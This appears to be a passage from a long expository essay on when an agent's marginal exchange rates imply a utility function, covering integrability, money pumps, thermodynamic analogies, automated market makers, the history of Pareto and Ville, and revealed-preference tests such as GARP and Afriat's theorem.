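When an ideal gas at temperature T and volume V undergoes a small, slow change, it absorbs heat equal to c × (change in T) + R × (T/V) × (change in V), where c and R are constants. If we set both constants to 1, this has the same form as the value in coins of a gift to the pool, which is (change in m) + (m/x) × (change in x). Temperature corresponds to coins and volume to tea. Real gases have other constants, which would match a pool that weights coins and tea differently.

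The heat needed to double both the gas's volume and its temperature depends on the order, just as the value of the owner's gifts did. Expanding the gas first takes less heat than warming it first. But if we divide each small amount of heat by the temperature at which the gas absorbs it, the total is the same on every slow route. Kiel University's *The inverse temperature as an integrating factor* explains that 1/T is therefore called an integrating factor, and the quantity it produces is the entropy.

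A trade at the agent's own marginal rates keeps the agent on one indifference surface, just as a slow change in which a gas absorbs no heat keeps the gas at the same entropy. An isolated gas moves towards higher entropy, as an agent moves towards higher utility, so entropy corresponds to utility without the change of sign that potential energy requires.

The comparison also provides another way to state the integrability condition. In 1909, Constantin Carathéodory based the second law of thermodynamics on the axiom that near any equilibrium state there are others that a system cannot reach without exchanging heat (LibreTexts, *Caratheodory Statement of the Second Law*). A physics text hosted by the City University of New York gives the underlying theorem, that an integrating factor exists if some nearby points are out of reach.

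Applied to an agent, the theorem is about which bundles an outsider can lead it to by trading at its marginal rates. If every bundle in a region has others nearby that the outsider can't lead it to, the agent has a utility function in that region. If the outsider can lead it to all nearby bundles, they can bring it back to the same tea and sugar with fewer coins, which is a money pump. At the altered sugar price, the agent loses a coin going round the square in one direction and gains one going the other way, so smaller or repeated loops can bring it to any nearby amount of money. The economists Leonid Hurwicz and Marcel Richter treated utility and thermodynamics together in *An integrability condition with applications to utility theory and thermodynamics* (1979).

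The parallel is weaker in the choice of integrating factor. Bodies in contact settle at a common temperature, which physicists can use to choose the same factor for all of them. Trade equalises people's marginal rates but doesn't put their marginal utilities of a coin on a common scale.

### Tests with one good prove nothing

Suppose a tester studies only tea and coins. An agent that buys tea and later sells it has to go back through the same holdings at the same prices. This loop encloses no area, so the agent always breaks even, whatever its prices are. If the prices change smoothly with its holdings, a utility function for tea and coins always exists.

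According to *Thermodynamics of Gyula Farkas*, the mathematician Johann Friedrich Pfaff (1765–1825) proved that an integrating factor always exists for two variables, but only under certain conditions for three or more. Suda makes the same point about demand, and argues that some critics accused Pareto of an error because they confused the ordinal condition with the cardinal one.

The agent at the altered sugar price would pass any number of these tests. A tester could study its trades between tea and coins, then its trades between sugar and coins, and find a utility function each time. The loss appears only if the tester varies both goods and trades them in different orders. So consistent trade-offs between one good and money don't show whether an agent has a utility function over several goods. The smallest informative test has three goods, one of which can be money.

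With more goods, an observer can also test for agents with more than one utility function. Chiappori and Ekeland consider a household of two people who always reach an efficient outcome, but whose relative influence changes with prices. The household's purchases needn't come from a single utility function, but they must satisfy a weaker condition, under which an observer can recover the intersection of two indifference surfaces, one for each person. The mathematical form of that condition holds automatically with four or fewer goods, so testing whether two utility functions are enough requires at least five.

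### Regions with holes

Matching cross-derivatives guarantee that a loop nets to zero only if we can fill the loop with rectangles. Suppose an agent refuses to hold bundles close to 5 pounds of tea and 5 of sugar. Let r be the distance of its holdings from that point, so r² = (x − 5)² + (y − 5)², and suppose it accepts only bundles where r is at least 1. Its prices are

- p(x) = 10 − (y − 5)/r²
- p(y) = 10 + (x − 5)/r²

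Both prices stay between 9 and 11, and their cross-derivatives match at every bundle the agent accepts. Any loop of trades that doesn't go round the forbidden region costs the agent nothing. But suppose the agent's holdings start below and to the left of the region. An outsider sells the agent tea and then sugar until the holdings are above and to the right of the region, then buys back the tea and then the sugar. The agent loses 2π coins, or about 6.28. These prices are Knill's vortex with 10 added to each component to keep them positive.

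The hole may also be in the tester's data. Suppose the agent does trade near 5 pounds of each, but nobody has asked for its prices there. If its prices vary smoothly, a loss of 6.28 coins means that they fail the cross-derivative test somewhere in the untested region. A tester can guard against this by testing prices inside the gap or by trading all the way round it. Chiappori and Ekeland avoid the problem by assuming a convex region, which contains the straight line between any two of its points.

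When prices depend on money, Frobenius's theorem provides indifference surfaces near each bundle, but they may not extend across the whole region. Border presents a theorem by Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa that extends a similar result for demand to all prices. One of its assumptions limits how strongly purchases can respond to income.

### A potential is not yet a maximum

Economists usually want a utility function in order to explain what an agent chooses, and a potential alone doesn't do that. Suppose an agent's prices are

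- p(x) = 10 − 2x − 3y
- p(y) = 10 − 3x − 2y

Both cross-derivatives are −3, so there is a potential, U = 10x + 10y − x² − y² − 3xy. The agent's marginal rate for each good also falls as it gets more of that good. If the market charges 5 coins a pound for both goods, the agent's marginal rates equal the market prices when it holds a pound of each. That bundle costs 10 coins and is worth 15 to the agent. But 2 pounds of tea and no sugar also cost 10 and are worth 16, so the agent would be better off buying only one of the goods.

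The slopes therefore balance at the bundle of a pound each, but this bundle is not a maximum, because an extra pound of one good lowers the price of the other good more than its own. A maximum also requires a condition on curvature. When money doesn't affect prices, it is enough for U to be concave, which means that no straight line between two points on its graph passes above the graph. U is concave with the prices 10 − 2x − y and 8 − x − 2y, because each good affects its own price more than the other's.

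If the agent stops wherever its marginal rates match the market's, its choices can contradict each other even though every loop nets to zero. Suppose it has 20 coins to spend or keep.

| Market price of tea and sugar | Agent's choice | Cost of the other choice, including coins kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 1 lb tea, 1 lb sugar, 10 coins | 19.92 |
| 5.20 and 4.80 | 1.2 lb tea, 0.8 lb sugar, 9.92 coins | 20 |

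In each case it could have afforded the other choice. It also bought more tea when tea became more expensive. These choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that someone who picks one bundle when another is affordable should not pick the second when the first is affordable. Hurwicz and Richter (1979), in *Ville Axioms and Consumer Theory*, prove more generally that a continuous version of the no-loop condition is equivalent to the symmetry needed for integrability, yet does not imply even the weak axiom.

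Hurwicz and Uzawa's theorem has a separate assumption for each of the two requirements. It starts from demand, the quantities that someone buys at given prices and income. Both assumptions concern price rises where the buyer gets just enough extra income to afford the old bundle. The first, symmetry, is that the effect of tea's price on purchases of sugar equals the effect of sugar's price on purchases of tea. The second concerns curvature and implies, for example, that the buyer never buys more tea after a compensated rise in its price. If both assumptions hold, demand is smooth, the buyer spends all their income, and the effect of income on demand is limited, then the purchases maximise some utility function.

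Border works out the utility function for two simple demand rules. If a buyer always spends a fixed share a of their income on the first good, their utility is xᵃy¹⁻ᵃ, apart from a constant. With equal shares, this ranks bundles in the same order as a constant-product pool. If a buyer instead buys 10 − 5p units at price p, whatever their income, their utility is their money minus (10 − x)²/10. Its derivative with respect to x is (10 − x)/5, the price at which they would buy x units.

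### A prediction market with a potential

Designers of automated markets face the same problem in reverse, because they can choose the potential first and derive the prices from it. The economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule does this for prediction markets, in which a share pays $1 if a particular outcome occurs. The program always offers to trade. If traders hold q₁ shares of the first outcome and q₂ of the second, its cost function is

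C = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)),

where b controls how slowly prices change. A trader pays the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The price of a very small number of shares is the slope of C, and the two prices always add up to $1.

With b = 100 and no shares sold, each price is $0.50 and C is 100 × ln 2 = 69.3. If someone buys 50 shares of the first outcome, C rises to 97.4, so the shares cost about $28.10. The first price is now $0.62 and the second is $0.38. Buying 50 shares of the second outcome then costs about $21.90. The total is $50, and one of the two sets is certain to pay out $50.

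The prices don't depend on how much cash the program has, so the simple cross-derivative test applies. At the start, one more share of either outcome lowers the price of the other by about a quarter of a cent. The effects are equal because both prices are slopes of the same function.

In *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making* (2010), Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan ask which markets must have a cost function. They start with path independence, the condition that a bundle must cost the same whether a trader buys it all at once or in parts. This condition alone guarantees a cost function. Let C(q) be the cost of buying a bundle q at the start. Buying q and then r must cost the same as buying both together, so the second purchase costs C(q + r) − C(q). The same argument applies to any number of trades.

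Abernethy and colleagues add four further conditions:

- The cost function is smooth enough for every security to have a price at each moment.
- Buying a bundle never lowers its price.
- No purchase makes a profit whatever the outcome.
- Traders can move the prices to match any belief about the outcomes.

Under these conditions, C must be convex, meaning that it curves upwards or stays straight in every direction. If there is a share for each outcome, the prices that traders can reach are exactly the possible probability distributions.

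Path independence rules out profitable round trips, while the ban on sure profits concerns what the shares eventually pay. A program that sold shares in both outcomes at a fixed $0.40 each would satisfy path independence, but anyone could buy one of each for $0.80 and receive $1. *Non-Convex Market Makers* (Cotton, 2026) shows that a program can rule out both kinds of gain without a convex cost function. Convexity comes from requiring that buying a bundle never lowers its price. In one of the paper's non-convex examples, a large trade costs nothing, although its first half alone would cost something.

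### Exchanges that hold a product constant

Many cryptocurrency exchanges use pools like the one with tea, sugar and coins. Uniswap, one of the best known, keeps the product of its holdings of two assets constant. Frongillo, Papireddygari and Waggoner (2023), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets*, study all exchanges that accept a trade only if it keeps some function of their holdings unchanged. They show that such a function has to exist if an exchange without fees satisfies three axioms:

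- It never accepts a trade if it would also accept another that is better for the trader in some asset and no worse in any.
- A trader can combine any two successive trades into one.
- A trader can offer any bundle and receive some amount of any other bundle in return.

In the proof, the exchange can reach a fixed set of holdings from its starting point, and it can reach any of them in a single trade. Frongillo and colleagues can therefore use a function that is 0 on this set and 1 everywhere else. This function reproduces every trade the exchange accepts, but it does not show whether the exchange would be better or worse off with other holdings. Similarly, an observer who sees an agent make only trades that leave it indifferent, starting from one set of holdings, learns about only one indifference surface.

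A fourth axiom requires that repeating a trade never gets the trader a better rate. For a single starting point, the exchange then has an increasing, concave potential. If the exchange can start from any holdings, and the trades it accepts depend only on what it holds now, one continuous potential covers every starting point. This potential is quasiconcave, meaning that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two. Frongillo and colleagues conjecture that some of these potentials cannot be made concave by relabelling their levels.

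They also show how to convert a prediction market into such an exchange, and back. One share of each outcome is certain to pay $1 in total, so this set of shares can replace cash. For a constant-product pool that starts with k shares of each of two outcomes, the conversion gives the cost function

C = ½ × (q₁ + q₂ + √(4k² + (q₁ − q₂)²)).

The following table compares it with Hanson's rule, with k and b both equal to 100.

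| Shares of one outcome | Hanson's rule | Constant product |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first 50 | $28.1 | $28.1 |
| Price after 50 | $0.62 | $0.62 |
| Cost of the first 300 | $235.5 | $230.3 |
| Price after 300 | $0.95 | $0.92 |
| Most the operator can lose | $69.3 | $100 |

For small trades the two are almost indistinguishable, because their prices start at the same level and initially change at the same rate. After 300 shares they differ by several dollars. A tester who had seen only small trades near the starting point probably could not tell which potential a program used.

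Neither program earns anything from a trader who buys shares and sells them back, because a round trip costs nothing, so operators often charge fees. Cotton shows that a fixed fee per share acts as a spread around the marginal price. With a fee of 1 cent, the first trader under Hanson's rule would pay about $0.51 to buy a share or receive about $0.49 for selling one, and buying 50 shares and selling them back would cost $1 in fees. The potential still determines the middle of the spread, but anyone who saw only the prices traders paid and received would have to remove the fee before applying the cross-derivative test.

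## When the order of trades matters: mistake or preference

One agent in the previous section priced tea at 10 − 2x − y coins a pound and sugar at 8 − 2y, where x and y are the pounds of tea and sugar it holds. An outsider gained a coin by selling it a pound of tea and then a pound of sugar, and then buying back the tea first and the sugar second. The trades alone don't show why the agent lost the coin. It may have made a mistake, or it may like getting tea before sugar and be willing to pay for that. Or something the observer left out, such as the agent's mood, may have changed along the way. Economists have argued since 1906 about how to interpret trades that return an agent to its original goods but leave it with a different amount of money.

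### Volterra's remark and Pareto's reply

In 1906 the economist Vilfredo Pareto published a textbook, *Manuale di economia politica*, whose mathematics started from indifference curves because nobody could measure utility directly. In *L'economia matematica ed il nuovo manuale del prof. Pareto*, the mathematician Vito Volterra (1906) praised Pareto for admitting that he, like Fisher, had been wrong to believe that one could in general work out a person's utility from market equilibrium.

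Volterra thought that Pareto's book should have studied more closely the step from two goods to three or more, where marginal rates may no longer have an integrating factor. Pareto had already examined the question in an earlier article, with an argument that reminded Volterra of physicists' reasoning about closed cycles, and Volterra only wished that the book had repeated it. He added that the case Pareto stressed needs no check. In that case, the coefficient of each good depends only on the amount of that good, so every cross-derivative is zero.

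Pareto replied the same year with a theory of cycles that don't close, connecting the missing integrating factor with the order of consumption. The agent's prices can be read as the pleasure it gets from a little more tea or sugar, given what it has already consumed. A pound of tea followed by a pound of sugar then gives 16 units of pleasure, while sugar followed by tea gives 15. The agent enjoys sugar just as much after tea but enjoys tea less after sugar, which is a preference rather than a mistake.

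Pareto also claimed that utility is measurable if total utility depends on the order of consumption but marginal utilities don't. He argued that only one utility scale then fits, apart from the choice of zero and unit, which is also how Celsius and Fahrenheit differ. Scapparone (2009), in *Order of consumption and measurability of utility*, found that the 1906 proof fails because Pareto assumes partway through that the order makes no difference. Pareto gave a correct but incomplete proof in the French edition of 1909.

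Others have faulted Pareto's 1906 reply to Volterra for answering a different question. *The Paretian Theory of Ophelimity in Closed and Open Cycles* (Montesano, 2006) argues that Volterra was asking when marginal rates are integrable, whereas Pareto wanted to know how to measure marginal utilities. Giovanni Battista Antonelli had already published the integrability condition in 1886. Suda's defence of Pareto relies mainly on papers from 1892–93, so it doesn't vindicate the 1906 reply.

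A taste for consuming goods in a certain order also need not make the order of trades matter. Suppose the consumer shops before the meal and can then choose what to have first. Having the tea first is always better, so the most pleasure that x pounds of tea and y pounds of sugar can give is 10x + 8y − x² − y². While shopping, the consumer should pay 10 − 2x for tea and 8 − 2y for sugar, whichever they buy first. The cross-derivatives of these prices match, so the payments around any loop of purchases and sales sum to zero.

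The order of consumption can affect the prices only if the consumer uses up each good as it arrives. But someone who has drunk the tea can't sell it back, so the round trip that cost the agent a coin couldn't happen. An open loop in trade requires the agent to care about the order of the trades themselves.

### Errors and changing tastes

In 1936, the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen questioned whether people have the stable preferences that the mathematics requires. *Two faces of the same Georgescu-Roegen* (Oliveira and Portella, 2017) identifies two separate reasons for his doubt.

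One explanation for why the order of trades matters was that people make errors of perception when they compare goods. They sometimes choose the good they like less, and the probability of this falls as they get to know the goods but never reaches zero. The other explanation was that experience changes tastes. How much someone enjoys a bundle can depend on what they consumed on the way to it, so a person who returns to the same holdings may have different preferences.

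If an open loop comes from unfamiliarity, the loss should shrink as the agent repeats the trades. If experience has instead changed the agent's tastes, repetition may make the loss smaller or larger, and the agent may not want to correct it.

Georgescu-Roegen also argued that integrating the marginal rates doesn't show that a person is indifferent between all the bundles on a resulting surface. The surface connects bundles through a series of tiny steps, each of which leaves the person indifferent, but someone who cannot detect tiny differences might still prefer one end of the series to the other. He later compared the usual theory of choice to a bird that surveys the ground and dives at the best spot. He thought a more realistic comparison might be a worm, which chooses a direction from where it is and moves that way.

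Hosoya (2024), in *The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization*, studies a consumer much like the worm, who knows only their marginal rates at the current bundle and keeps moving in some direction that seems better. He asks when this consumer is sure to settle at the bundle where their marginal rates match market prices, whichever improving directions they take. The rates must come from a utility function with the right curvature, provided that they don't change too abruptly and the path doesn't approach the edge of the possible bundles. Otherwise, the consumer can follow some improving path without settling at that bundle, and may go in circles.

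### Cycles in which every step is an improvement

The French mathematician Jean Ville based a theorem on such circles in 1946. He came to the subject while teaching price indices at the University of Lyon, as he recalls in *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville* (2009), a translation of his 1955 account. He was trying to separate changes in people's standard of living from changes in the value of money, and in doing so found conditions for a utility function.

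Ville's condition is that no path of small trades can return to its starting bundle if each trade is an improvement at the agent's current marginal rates. The tea and sugar agent violates this condition. Suppose the outsider improves each of the four trades by a quarter of a coin, spread evenly over the small purchases or sales that make up that trade.

| Trade | At the agent's own prices | Improved by a quarter of a coin |
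|---|---|---|
| Agent buys tea | pays 9 | pays 8.75 |
| Agent buys sugar | pays 7 | pays 6.75 |
| Agent sells tea | receives 8 | receives 8.25 |
| Agent sells sugar | receives 7 | receives 7.25 |
| Whole loop | loses 1 | breaks even |

The agent counts four gains, worth one coin in total, yet it ends with exactly what it started with. No utility function can fit these trades, because it would have to rise at every step and still end at its starting value. Hosoya also proves the converse, that if no such path exists and the rates don't change too abruptly, the rates come from a utility function.

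Hurwicz and Richter prefer Ville's condition to the equivalent requirement that cross-derivatives match, because Ville's condition describes behaviour directly. Few economists noticed Ville's condition at first. *Houthakker and Ville's contributions to demand theory* credits Ville with a one-page proof that preceded Hendrik Houthakker's better-known 1950 work and was independent of it. An English version, Ville and Newman's *The Existence-Conditions of a Total Utility Function*, appeared in 1951.

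Houthakker worked with purchases instead of marginal rates. The weak axiom compares two purchases at a time, and his condition, the strong axiom, extends the comparison to chains. If someone buys A when B is affordable, B when C is affordable, and so on, then A must be unaffordable when they buy the last bundle in the chain. The longer chains matter because in 1960 the mathematician David Gale found an example with three goods that satisfies the weak axiom but not the strong one. Houthakker's version is also easier to check against data, since an observer sees separate purchases rather than a continuous path.

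Paul Samuelson, who had introduced the weak axiom, came to accept that it did not settle integrability on its own. In a 1950 paper, he imagined a consumer who is indifferent between bundles X and Y, between Y and Z, and between Z and a smaller copy of X, with perhaps 10 per cent less of every good. Such a consumer, whom Samuelson called "easily cheated", would accept the three swaps in turn and end up with the smaller bundle. Hosoya shows that anyone who violates Ville's condition can end up with a smaller copy of their original bundle after three stages of this kind.

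Samuelson's example makes the loop look like a mistake only if the bundles contain everything the consumer cares about. Pareto could have replied that the consumer enjoyed the swaps. The philosopher and historian of economics D. Wade Hands, whom Oliveira and Portella quote, makes a related complaint. He argues that before 1950 economists used the word "integrability" for several concerns, including the order of consumption and whether people have well-ordered preferences at all. Samuelson built the theory on the quantities people buy at given prices and incomes. In Hands's view, this "just changed the question" without solving the old problem.

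### A potential without a conservation law

Montesano's *Il contributo di La Volpe alla teoria dinamica dell'economia* summarises a footnote in which Pareto presented the consumer as a particle. The particle's position is the quantities of goods the consumer has, and the force on it is the marginal utilities of those goods. In *More Heat Than Light* (1989), the historian of economics Philip Mirowski accused economists of borrowing the energy potential from physics without its conservation law.

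The agent whose tea and sugar prices are 10 − 2x − y and 8 − x − 2y has a potential U. When it trades at its own prices, U plus its coins stays constant, much like a conserved energy. If it instead buys its first pound of tea from a shop for 5 coins, U rises by 9, so the sum rises by 4. In mechanics, an object that moves to a lower potential energy gains an equal amount of kinetic energy. The agent has no other quantity that falls by 4 to offset the gain, so nothing is conserved in ordinary trade.

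This doesn't undermine the derivation of a utility function, which requires only that loops close. But it is a reason not to carry over more of the physics, such as the idea that one trader's gain in utility must be another's loss.

Hands responded to Mirowski in a 1993 essay on integrability, symmetry and utility as potential energy. His later history of the subject also bears on Mirowski's charge. It describes economists arguing for decades about whether a person's marginal rates have a potential at all, rather than simply taking one over from physics. In *What a Difference a Sum (∑) Makes*, Hands (2012) follows the same question from individuals to markets, where theorems from the 1970s concern which total demands could come from many utility maximisers. Economists regarded the results for individuals as a success but those for markets as bad news.

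### Removing the circular part of a preference

The comparison with physics has reappeared in work on AI alignment. In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Michael Aird develops Justin Shovelain's idea of drawing preferences as a vector field. Each point stands for a state of the world, such as a particular level of wealth and security. The arrow at that point shows which way an agent would like to move, and its length shows how strongly. If the field has no curl, the arrows point uphill on a utility function.

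Aird's example of curl is a buyer who prefers car A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. Aird places the cars on a plane by weight and sportiness, and sketches a field of arrows that circles through all four. The sketch also implies preferences for other cars. A buyer with a light car of middling sportiness should want a heavier, sportier one, while a buyer with a heavy one should want one that is even heavier but less sporty. Aird acknowledges that many other fields would fit the same four preferences but give different predictions.

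He proposes to remove the inconsistency with the Helmholtz decomposition, which splits a suitable field into one part without curl and another without sources or sinks. The part without curl would give the agent a utility function. He suggests that engineers could use the method to correct an AI's inconsistent preferences, or to extract a consistent core from human ones, with as few changes as possible. He had not yet tried it and wasn't sure it would work in more than three dimensions. A commenter replied that, in any number of dimensions, one can look for the utility function whose slopes best match the arrows, and that under suitable boundary conditions this function is unique apart from an added constant.

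Even when the method works, the numerically smallest change may be a drastic one for the agent. Suppose the buyer would pay $300 to exchange B for A, and $100 for each of the other three swaps. The payments around the loop add up to $600. Least squares, the method used to repair the fruit table, subtracts $150 from each payment.

| Swap | Buyer would pay | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| B for A | $300 | $150 |
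| C for B | $100 | −$50 |
| D for C | $100 | −$50 |
| A for D | $100 | −$50 |

The repaired ranking is A, D, C, B. It keeps the strongest preference and reverses the other three. If the buyer would have paid $100 for every swap, the repair would rank all four cars equally.

The result can also depend on the choice of units, which is mathematically arbitrary. Measuring weight in pounds instead of thousands of pounds makes every slope in the weight direction a thousand times smaller, so errors about weight hardly count in the sum of squares. The repair will then preserve the buyer's preferences about sportiness at the expense of those about weight.

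### Circles over states and circles over histories

Linda Linsefors, whom Aird credits with a similar idea, disagreed that curl is always a fault. She argued in a comment that if the points of the field are states of the world, an agent may legitimately want to move along a particular path, including a circle or a spiral. Someone walking round a lake, for example, may want to end up where they started. But if the points are entire histories of the world, circular preferences are inconsistent and the curl should be removed. She then asked what the vector field would be in that case, since an agent doesn't move from one complete history to another.

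In *Aggregating utility across time*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reaches a similar view through decision theory. A chess player wants to win but may also enjoy a surprising position at move 23, so two games that end in the same win can differ in value. He therefore counts the whole sequence of stages as the outcome, and takes its utility to measure how much the agent prefers that sequence to others.

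Including a full record of trades in an agent's state accommodates every preference about order, but it leaves no loops on which to test the loop condition. No sequence of trades can return the agent to its starting state, because each trade adds to the record. If the agent buys tea and sells it again, the record contains two more trades than before, so the agent is in a new state even if its tea and coins are unchanged.

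The histories form a tree, in which each history after the first has exactly one predecessor. A spanning tree uses all n − 1 links between the n histories, so no links are left to check for consistency. We can always construct a utility function by giving the history that the agent chose a higher number than the ones it turned down. These numbers never conflict, because each history is available only once.

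The construction works even for the trading program that lost 1,800 euros on every round trip. We assign its hundredth loss a higher utility than its ninety-ninth. The function does not help us predict the program's next trade, because that trade will create a history to which we have not yet assigned a number.

An agent's choices between complete histories can still be inconsistent. A tester could describe three ways to spend a day and find that someone prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. But the tester has to ask the three questions at different times and assume that the answers express the same preferences. If each answer is treated as specific to the history in which it was given, this test can't reveal an inconsistency either.

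A description that records only part of the history avoids the problem. For Grace's traveller, who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, it might be enough to record whether she has been to Paris this year. Her first trip isn't a closed loop, because she comes home having seen the city, but a second trip that year is. The description is therefore consistent with her paying for the first trip but not the second. If she flies every week, we need another explanation, such as the pleasure of each day she spends there.

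### How to diagnose an open loop

A tester should start by repeating the loop, because a single loss may be chance. Suppose the agent's price in each of the four tea and sugar trades is off by a random amount, typically half a coin. If the errors are independent, the total for a round trip is typically off by one coin, so a single one-coin loss could easily be chance. The average over 100 round trips is typically off by only a tenth of a coin, so if the average loss is still about one coin, random error doesn't explain it. The tester has to choose the loop in advance, because an outsider who waits for favourable errors can profit even from an agent whose errors average zero.

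The loop should be run in both directions, because a spread costs the agent coins either way, whereas an order effect changes sign when the direction is reversed. If the agent loses 1.40 coins in one direction and gains 0.60 in the other, the results are consistent with a spread that costs 0.40 per round trip and an order effect of 1 coin. Comparing early rounds with late ones shows whether the loss fades with experience, as it should if it comes from Georgescu-Roegen's errors of perception.

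If the loss persists, the tester can explain that the four trades together will leave the agent with the same tea and sugar and one coin fewer, then offer them as a single package. An agent that values the sequence itself should accept, just as people pay for fairground rides that end where they began. An agent that made a mistake should refuse and want to change at least one of its prices.

Some agents may refuse the package but accept each trade when it comes up separately. This is good evidence that their judgements are inconsistent, but it doesn't show which to correct. Whoever repairs the prices has to decide whether to trust an agent's judgement of the package or its judgements of the individual trades.

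The agent may instead accept that it lost a coin but say that something had changed. The tester should then name the variable that changed and predict its effect before running more trials, because testing enough variables will nearly always turn up one that fits. Linsefors, for example, says her values depend on her mood. When she is sad, she cares only about being happy again, and when she is happy, she also cares about truth and other people.

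Suppose someone values a concert ticket at 10 coins when cheerful and 6 when gloomy. If they buy it when cheerful and sell it when gloomy, they lose 4 coins. A tester can check whether mood explains the loss by having them buy and sell in the same mood. If they still lose 4 coins, mood isn't the explanation. If they lose nothing, the explanation remains possible, but an outsider can still take 4 coins each time by selling them the ticket when they are cheerful and buying it back when they are gloomy. Including mood in the description of the goods permits this because the ticket counts as a different good in each mood, and mood can change without a trade. Wealth plays a similar role in a market, where the same total holdings can produce different exchange rates.

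The enlarged description rules something out only if the tester measures every rate in some loop during the same mood. The table of four fruits had 6 rates and 3 checks. If the owner's rates depend on two moods, and the tester measures all 6 in each mood, 6 of the 12 rates are free and the other 6 are checks. But suppose the tester measures each rate only once, pricing apples against the other three fruits in one mood and measuring each remaining rate on a different day, in a different mood. No loop then lies within a single mood, so there are no checks, and the description would fit any six positive numbers.

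## Testing the choices of people and language models

An observer usually has only a list of a buyer's purchases and the prices at the time, rather than the buyer's exchange rates at every bundle. Cyclical monotonicity tests whether a utility function could explain such a list if a coin were always worth the same to the buyer. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) tests whether one could explain the list when the worth of a coin can change.

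### When a coin is always worth the same

If the worth of a coin never changes, we can measure utility in coins, and the buyer picks the bundle with the greatest utility minus cost. Let x₁ be the bundle someone buys at prices p₁, and let p₁·x₁ be its cost. Any other bundle x₂ can then be better by no more than its extra cost, because otherwise the buyer would have chosen it:

U(x₂) − U(x₁) ≤ p₁·x₂ − p₁·x₁.

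Each purchase sets a limit like this for every other bundle. If we add the limits around a loop of purchases, the differences in utility cancel, so the extra costs must add up to zero or more. This condition is called cyclical monotonicity. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, explain that it is also sufficient for a utility function measured in constant money to exist. When it holds, the Bellman–Ford algorithm can find such a function by lowering the limits until they stop changing.

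The following buyer fails the test.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coins per pound of tea and of sugar | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| Bundle the buyer chose | 1 lb of each | 3 lb of each |
| Cost of that bundle | 2 | 12 |
| Cost of the other week's bundle | 6 | 4 |

The first purchase implies that the larger bundle is worth at most 6 − 2 = 4 coins more to the buyer than the smaller one, but the second implies that it is worth at least 12 − 4 = 8 coins more. An arbitrageur could sell the buyer the small bundle and buy the large one in week 1, losing 4 coins, then reverse the trade in week 2 and gain 8.

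The buyer could also have saved 4 coins by buying the large bundle in week 1 and the small one in week 2, but not if they had only 2 coins in week 1. They spent six times as much in week 2 although prices had only doubled, so they had probably become richer. In a similar example, Lanier and colleagues suggest that the goods might be festive ones, which people buy more of in the festive season even at higher prices.

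The result also depends on whether we adjust for inflation. If we do so by halving the second week's prices, the limits add up to zero and the buyer passes the test.

### GARP and Afriat's theorem

GARP avoids this problem by comparing costs only at a single week's prices. If someone buys bundle A when B costs no more, the purchase reveals that A is at least as good as B for them. These comparisons can form a chain, from A to B to C. GARP requires that if a chain leads from one bundle to another, the first was not cheaper than the last when the buyer chose the last. Houthakker's strong axiom is slightly stricter because it also rules out the two bundles costing the same.

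The buyer in the table satisfies GARP. In week 2 they chose the large bundle when the small one was cheaper, which reveals a preference for the large one. In week 1 they spent 2 coins, and the large bundle cost 6, so that purchase does not contradict that preference.

This is weak evidence, however, because the buyer could afford everything in week 2 that they could afford in week 1. As long as they spent their whole budget each week, no purchases could have failed the test.

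Afriat's theorem, which the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967, connects GARP to utility. As Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, presents it, these statements are equivalent for any finite list of purchases:

- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- Each purchase t has a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ such that, for every pair of purchases s and t, uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ).
- Some continuous, increasing and concave utility function makes every purchase the best the buyer could afford.

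Here uₜ is the utility of the bundle chosen at time t, and λₜ is the utility of an extra coin at that time. Like the integrating factor, λₜ converts money into utility. If every λₜ is the same, Afriat's inequalities become the bounds in cyclical monotonicity.

For the two weeks in the table, the inequalities require u₂ − u₁ to be at most 4λ₁ and at least 8λ₂, so a coin must be worth at least twice as much to the buyer in week 1 as in week 2. This is plausible even if the buyer's wealth did not change, because a coin bought twice as much in week 1.

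One solution is u₁ = 0, u₂ = 3, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = ¼. These numbers give a utility function in which each purchase t sets an upper limit of uₜ + λₜ × (pₜ·x − pₜ·xₜ) on the utility of any bundle x, and the utility of x is the lowest of these limits. If w is the total weight of tea and sugar in pounds, the limits are w − 2 and w/2. The lower of the two is 0 for the small bundle and 3 for the large one, matching u₁ and u₂. Many other functions also fit the purchases, including pounds of tea multiplied by pounds of sugar.

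Unlike the loop condition alone, the theorem also covers curvature. The agent that bought more tea when tea became more expensive had a potential, but its choices violated the weak axiom and so would also fail GARP.

### Measuring the size of a failure

The next buyer fails both tests.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coins per pound of tea and of sugar | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Bundle the buyer chose | 4 lb tea, 1 lb sugar | 1 lb tea, 4 lb sugar |
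| Cost of that bundle | 9 | 9 |
| Cost of the other week's bundle | 6 | 6 |

Each week the buyer chose the bundle that cost 3 coins more. Afriat's inequalities would require each bundle to be worse than the other, which is impossible for any positive λ₁ and λ₂. Getting richer can't explain these choices, because the buyer spent the same amount both times.

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so economists also measure how badly a list of purchases fails it. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, imagine an arbitrageur who buys each bundle when it is cheap and sells it to the buyer when it is expensive. Their money pump index is the arbitrageur's gain as a share of the buyer's spending. In this example, the arbitrageur gains 3 coins each week, so the index is 6/18, or one third.

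Afriat's efficiency index, also called the critical cost efficiency index, measures how much wasted spending we must allow for a buyer's choices to satisfy GARP. We count a purchase as revealing a preference over another bundle only if that bundle cost no more than some share of what the buyer spent. We lower the share from 1 until GARP holds, and the share we reach is the index. Here it is 6/9, or two thirds. A buyer who satisfies GARP has an efficiency index of 1 and a money pump index of 0.

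The two indices can disagree sharply. The purchases below follow a construction by Echenique and colleagues, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

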